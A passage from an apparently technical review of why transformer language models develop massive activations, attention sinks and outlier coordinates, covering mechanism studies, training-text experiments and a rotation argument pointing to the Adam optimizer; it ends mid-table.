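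$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{i} W_O^{(i)\top} W_V^{(i)\top}\,\tilde h_1 = W\,\tilde h_1$$

The first token's attention output is the same linear map W applied to its vector in every text, whereas a later token's output is a mixture that depends on the earlier text. Training can therefore shape W to turn first tokens towards one direction, s, without doing the same to later tokens. W can do this for nearly the whole vocabulary only if the tokens' vectors have something in common. Vectors that are still close to their random starting values may lack this common feature, which would explain the exceptions.

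A feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along s. In Llama models, this block takes two sets of weighted sums of its input, passes one set through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two sets together and writes the result to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, it changes little overall, so the block roughly multiplies one weighted sum by another. If both sums measure how far the input points along s, the output at coordinate k is

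$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the input and s, and d is the number of coordinates. The factor d appears because normalization gives every input the length √d. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates. For an input in a random direction, d cos²θ is about 1 on average, but for an input at 60 degrees to s it is 1,024. Even a moderate turn towards s thus increases the output about a thousandfold.

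The factor λ is very large for only a few coordinates, and these share nearly the same direction s. This explains why the affected coordinates spike together in almost constant ratios, but not why training made λ large for those coordinates in particular.

This type of feed-forward block makes amplification more efficient, but models can produce massive activations without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard version, 688 with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and 637 with attention blocks only. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers.

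### One layer and one coordinate

Two other studies from 2026 agree that massive activations arise in a feed-forward block near the start of the network, but they describe the trigger differently. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-sequence token. Before layer 7, normalization affects the first token much as it affects the others. At layer 7, much more of the first token's magnitude is in coordinates with large normalization gains, so it is larger than other tokens after normalization, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it greatly. Shi and colleagues consider the feed-forward block the main cause and think the gains control the final size.

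This is mostly compatible with the account from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who leave the gains out of their equations because each gain can be folded into the weights that follow it. λ and s in the equation above therefore already include the effect that Shi and colleagues attribute to the gains.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block where they arise. They gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, without a beginning-of-sequence token. In one sequence, coordinate 894 of the block's input was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. No other coordinate of the first token reached 2. They then gave the block random vectors. The output had massive activations when the largest value was at coordinate 894, but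 not when it was moved to coordinate 0 or 1742. Each of the five other models they tested has a coordinate of this kind, although in some of them the value there must be strongly negative to trigger massive activations.

Mao and colleagues also find that the output grows with the square of the trigger, but they disagree with Sun, Canziani and colleagues about SiLU. They compared SiLU's input and output for first tokens in six models and found that it leaves the values nearly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between input and output was 0.23, where an unchanged vector would give 1. In their derivation, SiLU suppresses some of the block's internal units, and the contribution of the rest still grows with the square of the trigger. The general mechanism still holds, but the equation that Sun, Canziani and colleagues give for it is accurate for fewer models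 than they suggest.

Mao and colleagues find that the trigger direction lies close to a coordinate axis, although it could in principle have been any direction in the input. There is therefore a privileged basis even before the massive activation appears. They do not explain why training selects that coordinate.

One of their own results suggests that the coordinate isn't the only cause of the massive activations. They overwrote it at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Its share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, including zero, and they report that the massive activations remained. Other tokens have values near zero at this coordinate and do not spike, so something else in the first token's vector must contribute.

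### How delimiters reach the same state

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that delimiters reach the same mechanism indirectly. The starting vectors of full stops and newlines point in nearly the same direction as the gains of the early normalization layers, so multiplying by the gains makes these vectors larger than those of other tokens. As a result, in many heads the delimiter attends mainly to itself, whatever comes before it, which leaves it almost as isolated as a first token. The same linear map then turns it towards s, and the feed-forward block amplifies it.

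The evidence for delimiters is thinner. All full stops in a text start from the same vector and pass through the same gains, so the explanation seems to imply that they should all spike. In Llama 2 7B, only the first one does. An earlier delimiter might change how later ones divide their attention, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't test this or explain why training aligned delimiters with the gains. Delimiters are frequent, have little meaning and mark boundaries, and any of these properties could be the reason.

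### What makes a token suitable

To find out why massive activations exist, Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they replaced the values with their averages over 100 texts, accuracy stayed at 68.9%. The model therefore depends on these values being large, but they work like a constant that the designers could have built in and don't store anything about the particular text.

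A constant of this kind has to be stored at some token, which then loses most of its own information. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, and a typical value is about 0.2. Normalization, before any gain is applied, shrinks them to about 55 and −32 and the typical value to 0.004. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same vector at every spike token, whatever word it stood for. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that delimiters are suitable because losing a full stop does less harm than losing a name, and that the first token is suitable because every later token can attend to it. They also suggest the spikes appear only after a few layers because the model must first pass the token's meaning on to other tokens. Their experiments don't test these conjectures.

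An and colleagues traced these values into the attention blocks of Llama 2 7B. Extreme weights in the second layer produce the extreme activations. In the third layer, these activations align a few coordinates of the token's key (the vector compared with other tokens' queries) with those queries, so the token receives a large share of the attention. This share varies from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. The token's value vector, which holds what other tokens would take from it, is small, so a head that attends to the token adds little to the residual stream. After comparing standard attention with four variants that have built-in biases or scaling factors, An and colleagues concluded that softmax causes the outliers and that the outliers let a head adjust the size of its output to the context.

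If the first token dominates attention because all later tokens can attend to it, another token that is just as available should be able to take its place. Kaul and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 model without the causal mask on the first ten tokens, so that those tokens could all attend to one another. They changed the training objective so that the model wasn't asked to predict tokens it could already see. One token still dominated attention, but it was the fifth, so the dominant token doesn't have to be the first. With the mask lifted, all later tokens can attend to any of the first ten, and the model apparently learned to use one of them.

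The result also limits the account in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. None of the ten tokens had to attend only to itself, so an attention sink can form without that isolation. But Kaul and colleagues show one model's attention map and do not report its activations, so the fifth token may not have had massive activations.

The causal mask alone is enough to favour the first token, though position vectors strengthen the effect. In an experiment with briefly trained GPT-2 models, the first token received the most attention in 33% of cases with position vectors and in 20% without them, counting each combination of attending token and head as one case.

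### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Inferring anything about massive activations from an attention map assumes that they occur at the tokens that receive unusually high attention. In ordinary models they usually do. An and colleagues found that over 95% of the activation outliers they identified in Llama 2 7B were at the same tokens as attention outliers. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed with their 7-billion-parameter models that small changes in design or training can separate massive activations from high attention. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

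| Change | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) in place of normalization | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
| Separate gate for each head | 6.4 | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate for all heads | 31.2 | 316 | 10.2 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |

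Extra normalization removes most of the massive activation but hardly affects the attention sinks. Training only on predictions late in the text reduces the sinks by more than two thirds, while the largest activation grows tenfold. A model can therefore have either one without much of the other. Perplexity stays about the same in both cases, so neither is necessary for good predictions.

If a model multiplies the output of attention by a gate computed from the current token, a head can output almost nothing without a sink. Giving each head its own gate removed most of the sinks and massive activations. A gate shared across heads removed most of the massive activations but only about a third of the sinks, because it cannot turn off one head while leaving another on. Fixed gates, which ignore the current token, had little effect on either. Sink ratios were between 41% and 44%, and the largest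 activations stayed at around 1,800 to 1,900.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues obtained a similar result with a 15-billion-parameter model. Separate gates for each head reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared across heads also reduced activations, but left the first token with 30.1% of the attention. Rizwan and colleagues tested gates in models with only about a million parameters. The largest activation fell by about half, from 74.9 to 36.2. The first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, which is small compared with the range of 8.9% to 45.5% across runs of the same ungated model. The gates stayed mostly open after such brief training, so these results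 are weak evidence about larger models.

In another experiment from the same study, Rizwan and colleagues kept the data, architecture and optimizer the same but trained the ungated model to predict only the answer at the end of each sequence, instead of a token at every position. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.9% and the largest activation fell to 26.2, with no loss of accuracy on the answers. Sinks seem to form when heads must produce an output at many positions where they have no useful information to add.

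The separation also appears in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the extreme values at sink tokens peak directly before an ordinary attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. When they trained models with that layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it. This is good evidence that the extreme values serve ordinary attention. Yet the sink token often does not have the largest activation in a layer, and the token with the largest activation changes from layer to layer. Adding gates to the ordinary attention layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them.

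Editing a trained model gives weaker evidence that massive activations and attention sinks are separable. When Mao and colleagues pushed coordinate 894 below −7.5, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's average share of attention fell from 89% to 46%. The 46% may overstate how much of the sink remained, because this measure is high for short texts even without a sink. In a ten-token sentence with even attention, the first token would score 29%, since the earliest tokens have few others to attend to.

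Kaul and colleagues found that softmax-1 nearly eliminates first-token dominance but barely changes per-token kurtosis at later positions. Evidence about attention sinks, including the test with the lifted mask, therefore cannot show what causes outlier dimensions that are large across most tokens.

### Frequency, position or role

The first token carries such large activations because of its position. In the seven Llama and Qwen models, nearly every vocabulary entry spikes when it comes first, however rare it is. The causal mask, which is part of the architecture, sets this position apart regardless of the statistics of the text. Mistral-7B is a partial exception because it responds to the beginning-of-sequence token rather than to whichever token comes first.

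It is less clear why delimiters carry large activations. Frequency alone cannot explain why the first full stop differs from the hundredth, but it may be one reason why large activations occur on full stops rather than nouns. Separating the effect of frequency from that of full stops' other properties requires training models on altered text.

The mechanism for first tokens doesn't apply to BERT, because BERT has no causal mask and its [CLS] token can attend to the whole text. The correlations with frequency that Puccetti and colleagues found in BERT therefore need a different explanation. The outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues studied also need one, because position explains why a few tokens have values in the thousands, but not why a coordinate is moderately large for almost every token.

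## What happens when the training text is changed

Researchers can test whether the text causes outliers by training the same model on different text while keeping the optimizer the same. Puccetti and colleagues did this with BERT in 2022. Later experiments of this kind used GPT-style models and mostly measured attention sinks. They are less direct evidence about outlier dimensions, because a model can have sinks without massive activations, and can have either of these without the other kind of outlier.

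### Three BERT models from the same starting weights

Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium, a smaller BERT with 512 coordinates, changing only how the text was prepared. The copies started with identical weights, and each trained for 327,500 steps on sequences of up to 256 tokens.

- In the first version, [SEP] followed every sentence.
- In the second, [SEP] came only at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made it about ten times rarer.
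- In the third, [SEP] again followed every sentence, but random rare tokens replaced half of the occurrences of common ones. A token counted as common if it made up more than one in 100,000 tokens of the original text.

They then measured each model's accuracy on MNLI, first intact and then with one outlier deleted at a time.

| Training text | Accuracy, intact (%) | Coordinate deleted | Accuracy after deletion (%) | Points lost |
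|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 378 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 281 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| [SEP] once per sequence | 79.2 | 378 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8 | 362 | 74.4 | 2.4 |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8 | 353 | 75.8 | 1.0 |

The second model's result is hard to reconcile with a simple frequency explanation. If the outlier mattered because [SEP] is so common, making [SEP] rarer should have made it matter less. Instead, deleting coordinate 378 did two and a half times as much damage as in the first model and left the second only 14 points above guessing. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more heavily than a model with two. They still conclude that [SEP] is part of the frequency effect. The only result that supports this is that coordinate 281 stopped mattering,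 and deleting it had lowered the first model's score by less than a point.

The third model is the best evidence for the data explanation. Its worst outlier accounted for a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 in the first model, although [SEP] was just as common in both. The difference must therefore come from the change to the ordinary tokens, and a frequent [SEP] is not enough to produce a damaging outlier.

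That change flattened the frequencies, but it also made the text much noisier. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so tokens below the threshold can make up at most 30% of the original text. The procedure must therefore have replaced roughly a third of all tokens with random ones, and probably more, so the model had to fill in masked words from a very noisy context. The frequencies also remained partly skewed, since "the" occurred half as often as before but still far more often than any rare token. A fourth model, trained on text whose replacement tokens followed the original frequencies, could have separated the effect of the noise from that of the flatter frequencies, because its text would have been just as noisy but as skewed as the original.

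### Which coordinates became outliers

The changed text also moved the outliers. Coordinate 378 was the damaging one in the first two models, while the third had its outliers at 353 and 362. Two independent runs would rarely produce the same coordinate out of 512 by chance, so the shared starting weights probably made an outlier at 378 more likely. But the third model had the same starting weights, so a large enough change to the text can move an outlier even when the random seed is the same.

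Even this is uncertain, because there was only one run for each text. It is unknown how often coordinate 378 would become an outlier in BERT-medium if the first run were repeated with the sentences in another order. Without repeated runs, it is also hard to say how much of the difference in damage (12.7 versus 31.8 points) is due to the rarer [SEP].

A more basic problem is that Puccetti and colleagues measured the damage from deleting coordinates but did not report how large the coordinates were. The third model did have two coordinates that stood out by size, but it did not depend strongly on them, and such dependence can take a long time to develop. They also examined a BERT-base model that Sellam and colleagues had saved at many stages of training. Its outliers were at coordinates 218 and 674 at every stage they checked, but deleting 218 clearly hurt the model only after about 80,000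 steps, and the damage kept growing until about a million. If noisy text slows learning, the third BERT-medium may have been at an earlier stage of the same process.

Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the damage may have shrunk partly because the third model was weaker overall. It was 2.8 points less accurate than the first when both were intact. That difference seems too small to explain the whole effect, but accuracy on one task is a crude measure of how far training has come. In their conclusion, they attribute outliers to the skewed frequencies of text and not to the transformer architecture as such. The experiment better supports their more cautious limitations section, where they say they cannot claim that the token distribution is the reason.

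### Random and fixed tokens at the start of a text

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained many small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million parameters excluding the vocabulary tables. They trained the standard model with AdamW on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of texts. They joined all the documents and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a sequence could begin with almost any word. They then altered one or two tokens near the start of every sequence and measured the share of attention heads in which a given position received, on average, more than 30% of the attention.

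| Change to every training sequence | Sink at first token (%) | Sink at second token (%) | Sink at third token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | – | – |
| Random first token | 27.0 | – | – |
| Random second token | 21.0 | – | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 2.0 | 14.1 | – |
| Same token always first | 74.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same token always second | 0 | 69.0 | 0 |
| Same token always third | 0 | 0 | 69.6 |

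Gu and colleagues trained a model on sequences whose first token was drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Most vocabulary entries are rare, so the model usually saw a rare token in first position, and the sink became somewhat stronger. This shows that a sink can form without common tokens in first position during training. Tests on trained Llama and Qwen models had not established this. Those models produce massive activations at nearly any token in first position, but they learned from ordinary text, where sequences often begin with common tokens.

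When the first two tokens were both random, most of the sink moved to the second. It is less clear why, because the first token was still the only one that could attend to nothing but itself, which should have made it the easiest to recognize. With more random tokens at the start, the sink tended to disappear.

The fixed tokens had the largest effect. A token that appears once in every 2,048-token sequence makes up only about 0.05% of the text, far less than "the" or the comma. Yet the sink formed on it wherever Gu and colleagues put it, and the number of heads with a sink roughly quadrupled. Frequency in the corpus is therefore a poor predictor of where the sink forms in these experiments. Unlike other tokens, the fixed token is always available at a known position and carries no information about the surrounding text.

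They didn't report massive activations for these altered texts, but they did for a related change. They treated the first five tokens as a given prefix that the model never had to predict, and adjusted the attention mask to match. The sink then formed on one of the five tokens, not always the first, and massive activations appeared on the same token. Kaul and colleagues had found that the sink moved in a similar test with ten tokens, but they didn't show whether the activations moved with it.

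### Less training data

Gu and colleagues also reduced the amount of distinct text while keeping the batch size and number of steps the same. The standard model went through its 5 billion tokens about four times, while the model with the least data went through its 50 million about 400 times. Sinks disappeared as the data shrank, and with 50 or 100 million tokens the share of heads with a sink stayed below 1%.

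A sample of 50 million tokens from the Pile has nearly the same skew as the whole collection and the same most common words. Skewed frequencies and AdamW together are therefore not enough to produce a sink. Results from Luo and colleagues' RoBERTa model without position vectors suggested the same about outlier dimensions.

Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data and not to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Their evidence is that the sink stayed small throughout training in the models with little data. But those models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is also when the sink first appears in the standard model. A sink had little time to form before overfitting began, so the two explanations remain difficult to separate.

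Training on more data can strengthen attention sinks while shrinking massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, its sink ratio rose from 46% to 63%, but its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

### Training with and without a beginning-of-sequence token

Developers choose whether to put a beginning-of-sequence token before every text, which makes it a natural version of Gu and colleagues' fixed token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep attention from mixing the tokens' vectors so much that they become too similar after many layers. If so, a sink needs only a token that all later tokens can attend to, and a special marker should be unnecessary.

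They trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, arranging the text in several ways. They then tested each model with and without the marker, using the same 30% threshold as Gu and colleagues.

| Arrangement in training | Marker present in the test | Heads with a sink at the first token (%) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only between documents | Yes | 65.1 | 2.69 |
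| Marker only between documents | No | 65.2 | 2.70 |
| Marker always first in the sequence | Yes | 90.8 | 2.69 |
| Marker always first in the sequence | No | 0.1 | 7.56 |
| Marker before each document, no attention across documents | Yes | 83.3 | 2.67 |
| Marker before each document, no attention across documents | No | 50.2 | 2.68 |

A sink forms under all three arrangements, and the models predict text equally well as long as the test matches their training. When the marker always comes first, the model learns to use that token as the sink. Without it, the sink vanishes and the loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity increase from about 15 to about 1,900). When the marker appears only between documents, the model learns to use the first position as the sink, whatever token is there.

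The last arrangement gives an intermediate result, probably because a long document can continue into the next sequence, which then starts with an ordinary word. The model would sometimes have to work without a marker during training, so it could learn to use both markers and ordinary first words.

These results may also explain why Mistral-7B, unlike the Llama models, needs its beginning-of-sequence token to form a sink. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this token from several trained models. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, where nearly all of the change was in the first two layers. They attribute Mistral's behaviour to its sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so tokens far into a text cannot attend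 to the first one. But Barbero and colleagues got the same collapse in a model that had no sliding window and was trained with the beginning-of-sequence token always in first place, so the token's placement during training could be enough to explain Mistral's behaviour.

### How the length of training affects the comparison

Peng and colleagues also trained models of roughly a billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with and without a beginning-of-sequence token. After 20 billion tokens of training, 36% of heads had a sink in the model with the beginning-of-sequence token, compared with 10% in the model without it. After 100 billion, the shares were 77% with it and 80% without it. The beginning-of-sequence token may therefore only make sinks form sooner, although the 20-billion-token results alone would suggest that it makes them much stronger.

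Peng and colleagues attribute the early difference to what the model has to predict at the first position. If every text starts with the same marker, the best prediction is always the overall distribution of first words, but if texts start with ordinary words, the best prediction depends on that word. They argue that learning this harder task interferes with the formation of the sink.

Dropping the prediction at the marker from the training objective, which was meant to reduce the interference, gave mixed results. At the lowest of three learning rates, the share of heads with a sink fell from 54% to 51%. At the next, it fell from 68% to 55%, and at the highest it rose from 33% to 57%. If the explanation were complete, sinks should have formed faster in all three cases. The share in the unmodified model ranged from 33% to 68% across learning rates that differed by less than a factor of two,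 so the early gap between 36% and 10% is weak evidence. The agreement after longer training is more convincing.

Gu and colleagues' standard model processed about 20 billion tokens in total, including repeats, so some of their smaller differences may also reflect how quickly the sink forms during training. The rise from 18% to 27% with a random first token could be one of these. Speed seems less likely to explain why a sink moved completely from the first token to the third.

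How long a model trains might also explain why two studies disagree about short texts. Barbero and colleagues varied the length of the training sequences while keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. Models trained on longer sequences developed more sinks, and those trained on 128-token sequences developed essentially none. For the same amount of text, 128-token sequences contain sixteen times as many first positions as 2,048-token sequences, so seeing more first tokens can't be what strengthens the sink. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained a sink ratio of 42% in a model that learned only from predictions at the first 256 positions. Their model was about 60 times as large and trained on 20 times as much text, and either difference could have given it time to form sinks that the smaller model did not form.

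### The same text with different predictions to make

The training objective can affect sinks as strongly as the text does. In the small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, scoring only the final answer instead of every position cut the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 4.9% on average. The three runs scored at every position varied widely (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%), but all were above the three scored only on the answer (5.1%, 4.6% and 5.0%).

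Both versions answered about a third of the questions correctly. Guessing at random among the four possible answers in the text would get a quarter right, so neither had learned the task well.

This experiment used artificial text with a vocabulary of 70 symbols. Most of each sequence was a repeated random pattern of 24 symbols, with half of the positions then overwritten at random. The symbols had nearly equal frequencies, unlike words in natural text, where a few such as "the" are far more common than the rest. Two of the three models still developed large sinks, so a sink can form without a strong skew in token frequency, at least in models with about a million parameters.

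Rizwan and colleagues also varied how much of the training text was overwritten. The first token received 43.8% of attention when half the positions were overwritten, and 9.5% when 15% were. They suggest that heads need a sink more often when less of the context is useful. But each figure comes from a single run, and both fall within the range of later runs on the noisier text alone, so the difference could be entirely due to chance. They present it only as the reason for choosing a setting.

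Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the scored positions in models of a more realistic size, using natural text.

| Positions that counted in the loss | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1 | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3 | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0 | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 7,193 | 10.6 |
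| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8 | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Leaving out the early positions nearly removed the sinks, while leaving out the late ones made little difference. They conclude that sinks mainly help when the model predicts from nearby words and a head would otherwise have to attend to distant, irrelevant tokens. Both groups found that changing which predictions count in training can remove most of the sink, even if the text stays the same. Their results differed for the largest activations, which fell by almost two thirds in the small models but grew in every large model that skipped the early positions, up to elevenfold.

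### Why these experiments leave the origin open

Changing the training text can move a sink from the first token to the third, make a model depend on a marker or on a position, and perhaps move an outlier from one coordinate to another. It is much less clear from these experiments whether skewed text creates the large values.

One reason is that the studies hardly measured whether most tokens share a large component, or whether that component lies along one coordinate. Puccetti and colleagues measured the damage from deletion, and the later studies measured attention or the largest single activation, none of which shows either property.

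These studies also cannot rule out the optimizer as a contributing cause, because it was much the same in all of them. Gu, Rizwan, Sun and their respective colleagues used AdamW, and Puccetti and colleagues followed BERT's original training method, which uses a version of Adam. If outliers require both skewed token frequencies and Adam, flattening the frequencies would reduce the outliers even though the text was not the only cause. Ordinary text does not seem to produce outliers under every optimizer. McClendon and colleagues cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers after replacing Adam.

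A cleaner experiment would vary the skew without changing the grammar or the amount of noise. No published training run seems to have done this, either by altering the text or by changing the tokenizer, and then measured outlier dimensions. Suitable artificial text already exists. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026), a comparison of Adam with a newer optimizer, generates sentences from a fixed grammar with 30 topics and uses one number, s, to control how strongly the most common words dominate within each word class. The training text uses s = 0, 0.5 or 1, while every model in the main comparison is tested on text with s = 0. The grammar is the same at every setting, but words may not be equally common even at s = 0, because each topic still makes some words more likely than others.

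The accounts predict different results for models trained with Adam on these three texts. If skewed frequencies create the shared component, the average vector should become shorter as s falls. If Adam can create outliers without skewed frequencies, per-token kurtosis should stay well above 3 even at s = 0. A shorter average vector that still lies along a few coordinates would suggest that the text determines its length but not its direction.

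## Why a rotation argument points to the optimizer

A symmetry argument can answer part of the question without any training runs. If a model, its starting weights and its training rule all treat every direction in the residual stream alike, the training text cannot make large values concentrate in single coordinates, however skewed its token frequencies are. Elhage and colleagues used this reasoning in 2023 to narrow down the causes of outliers, and came to suspect the Adam optimizer.

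### Rotating the residual stream

To rotate the residual stream, multiply every token's vector by the same matrix Q, chosen so that all lengths and angles stay as they were. The model's output stays the same if the weights change to match. Every matrix that writes to the stream, including the vocabulary table, gets an extra factor Q. Every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding matrix, gets the reverse rotation $Q^\top$:

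$$W_{\text{write}} \to Q\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\,Q^\top$$

Between writing and reading comes normalization. Suppose it subtracts no mean and has a single gain γ for all coordinates. A rotation doesn't change the length of x, so

$$\mathrm{Norm}(Qx) = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx\rVert} = Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

The next matrix then computes $W_{\text{read}}\,Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x) = W_{\text{read}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$, as before. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a whole network by following the rotation from the vocabulary table through every block to the output. All layers must share the same Q because they all add to the same residual stream.

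The rotation argument applies only to the residual stream. A feed-forward block applies a function such as SiLU to each of its hidden units separately, so those units can't be rotated in the same way and do have a special status.

### Gradient descent keeps the symmetry

Write θ for all the weights and R for the change that the rotation makes to them. The loss L is the same at θ and at Rθ, and differentiating this equality gives ∇L(Rθ) = R∇L(θ). One SGD step from the rotated weights is therefore the rotated version of the original step:

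$$R\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(R\theta) = R\,\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

With SGD, two runs that start from θ and Rθ and train on the same text in the same order stay rotated copies of each other throughout training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves this and notes that it also holds with momentum, which averages recent gradients. Singh points out that it holds with weight decay too, because weight decay shrinks all weights in proportion.

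The starting weights must also favour no direction. Weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero meet this condition, since a rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, but weights drawn independently from a uniform distribution do not strictly meet it.

If all these conditions hold, training is no more likely to produce a model with a large component on coordinate 308 than the same model with that component in any other direction. Very few directions lie close to an axis, so a large component would normally be spread over many coordinates.

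The text enters this argument only through L, so the steps above work for any text. Skewed frequencies can change what the model learns and how long the shared component becomes, but averaged over the starting weights, they can't pull that component towards an axis. A single run could still end up near an axis by luck. A commenter on a forum post by Caples and Neuhaus similarly argues that nothing in SGD opposes axis-aligned features, but that a run is extremely unlikely to start with them. The commenter guesses that outliers produced by Adam would survive a later switch to SGD.

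### Adam breaks the symmetry

At Adam's first step, both running averages contain a single gradient, so $\hat m$ equals g and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals |g|. Their ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight whose gradient isn't zero or tiny. Each such weight moves by the full learning rate, and its gradient affects only the direction.

The table shows this for two weights and a gradient of length 1. The steps are in multiples of the learning rate, without the minus sign.

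| Angle between gradient and first axis | Gradient | Length of SGD step | Sign-like step | Length of sign-like step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 10° | (0.98, 0.17) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Rotating the gradient doesn't change the length of SGD's step. Adam's sign-like step is 41% longer when the gradient is at 45 degrees to an axis than when it lies on the axis, and at 10 degrees the step also points in a different direction from the gradient. Rotating the problem therefore changes what Adam does, although it doesn't change the loss. Later in training, Adam's running averages cover many gradients and its steps look less like pure signs, but it still divides each entry by that entry's own typical size.

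A small change to the update rule would not fix this. Singh proves that if an update applies one fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient, some rotations of the gradient will not rotate the update in the same way. Adam's update does change to match when a rotation only reorders coordinates or flips their signs. Adam therefore does not make an outlier more likely at coordinate 308 than at 309, or more likely to be positive than negative. This is consistent with the two published copies of BERT-base, whose outliers differ in position and sign.

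Experiments confirm that Adam depends on the coordinates in which the program stores the weights. Singh trained pairs of small two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated queries and keys in its attention heads. With Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the outputs of two models that differed only by a tiny perturbation. With SGD, the rotation made no difference beyond rounding errors. Maes and colleagues used Adam to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in a randomly rotated version of its whole weight space, which made training 16% slower. Neither experiment concerns outliers, and Singh's rotation was inside the attention heads rather than in the residual stream.

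### The experiments of Elhage and colleagues

Elhage and colleagues started with a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted the coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 on at least one of 131,072 test tokens, a much looser criterion than being large for most tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, and the number grew through the layers. Per-token kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, so the heavy tails depended on the choice of coordinates.

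The researchers first suspected LayerNorm, so they trained a model without LayerNorm's mean subtraction and with a single gain shared by all dimensions. It predicted text as well as the original, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when they add large and small values. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might keep features of different sizes on different coordinates to avoid such rounding errors. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished single-gain model. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose by a tiny amount on average, much less than it varied between random seeds, so the finished model's performance hardly depended on its particular coordinates.

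Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applied the same rotation to the residual stream before reading it, then reversed that rotation on its output before adding it back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write used its own rotation. Both models learned about as well as the ordinary model.

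| Model | Per-token kurtosis in the residual stream | Per-token kurtosis after rotation, just before the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | (no rotation) |
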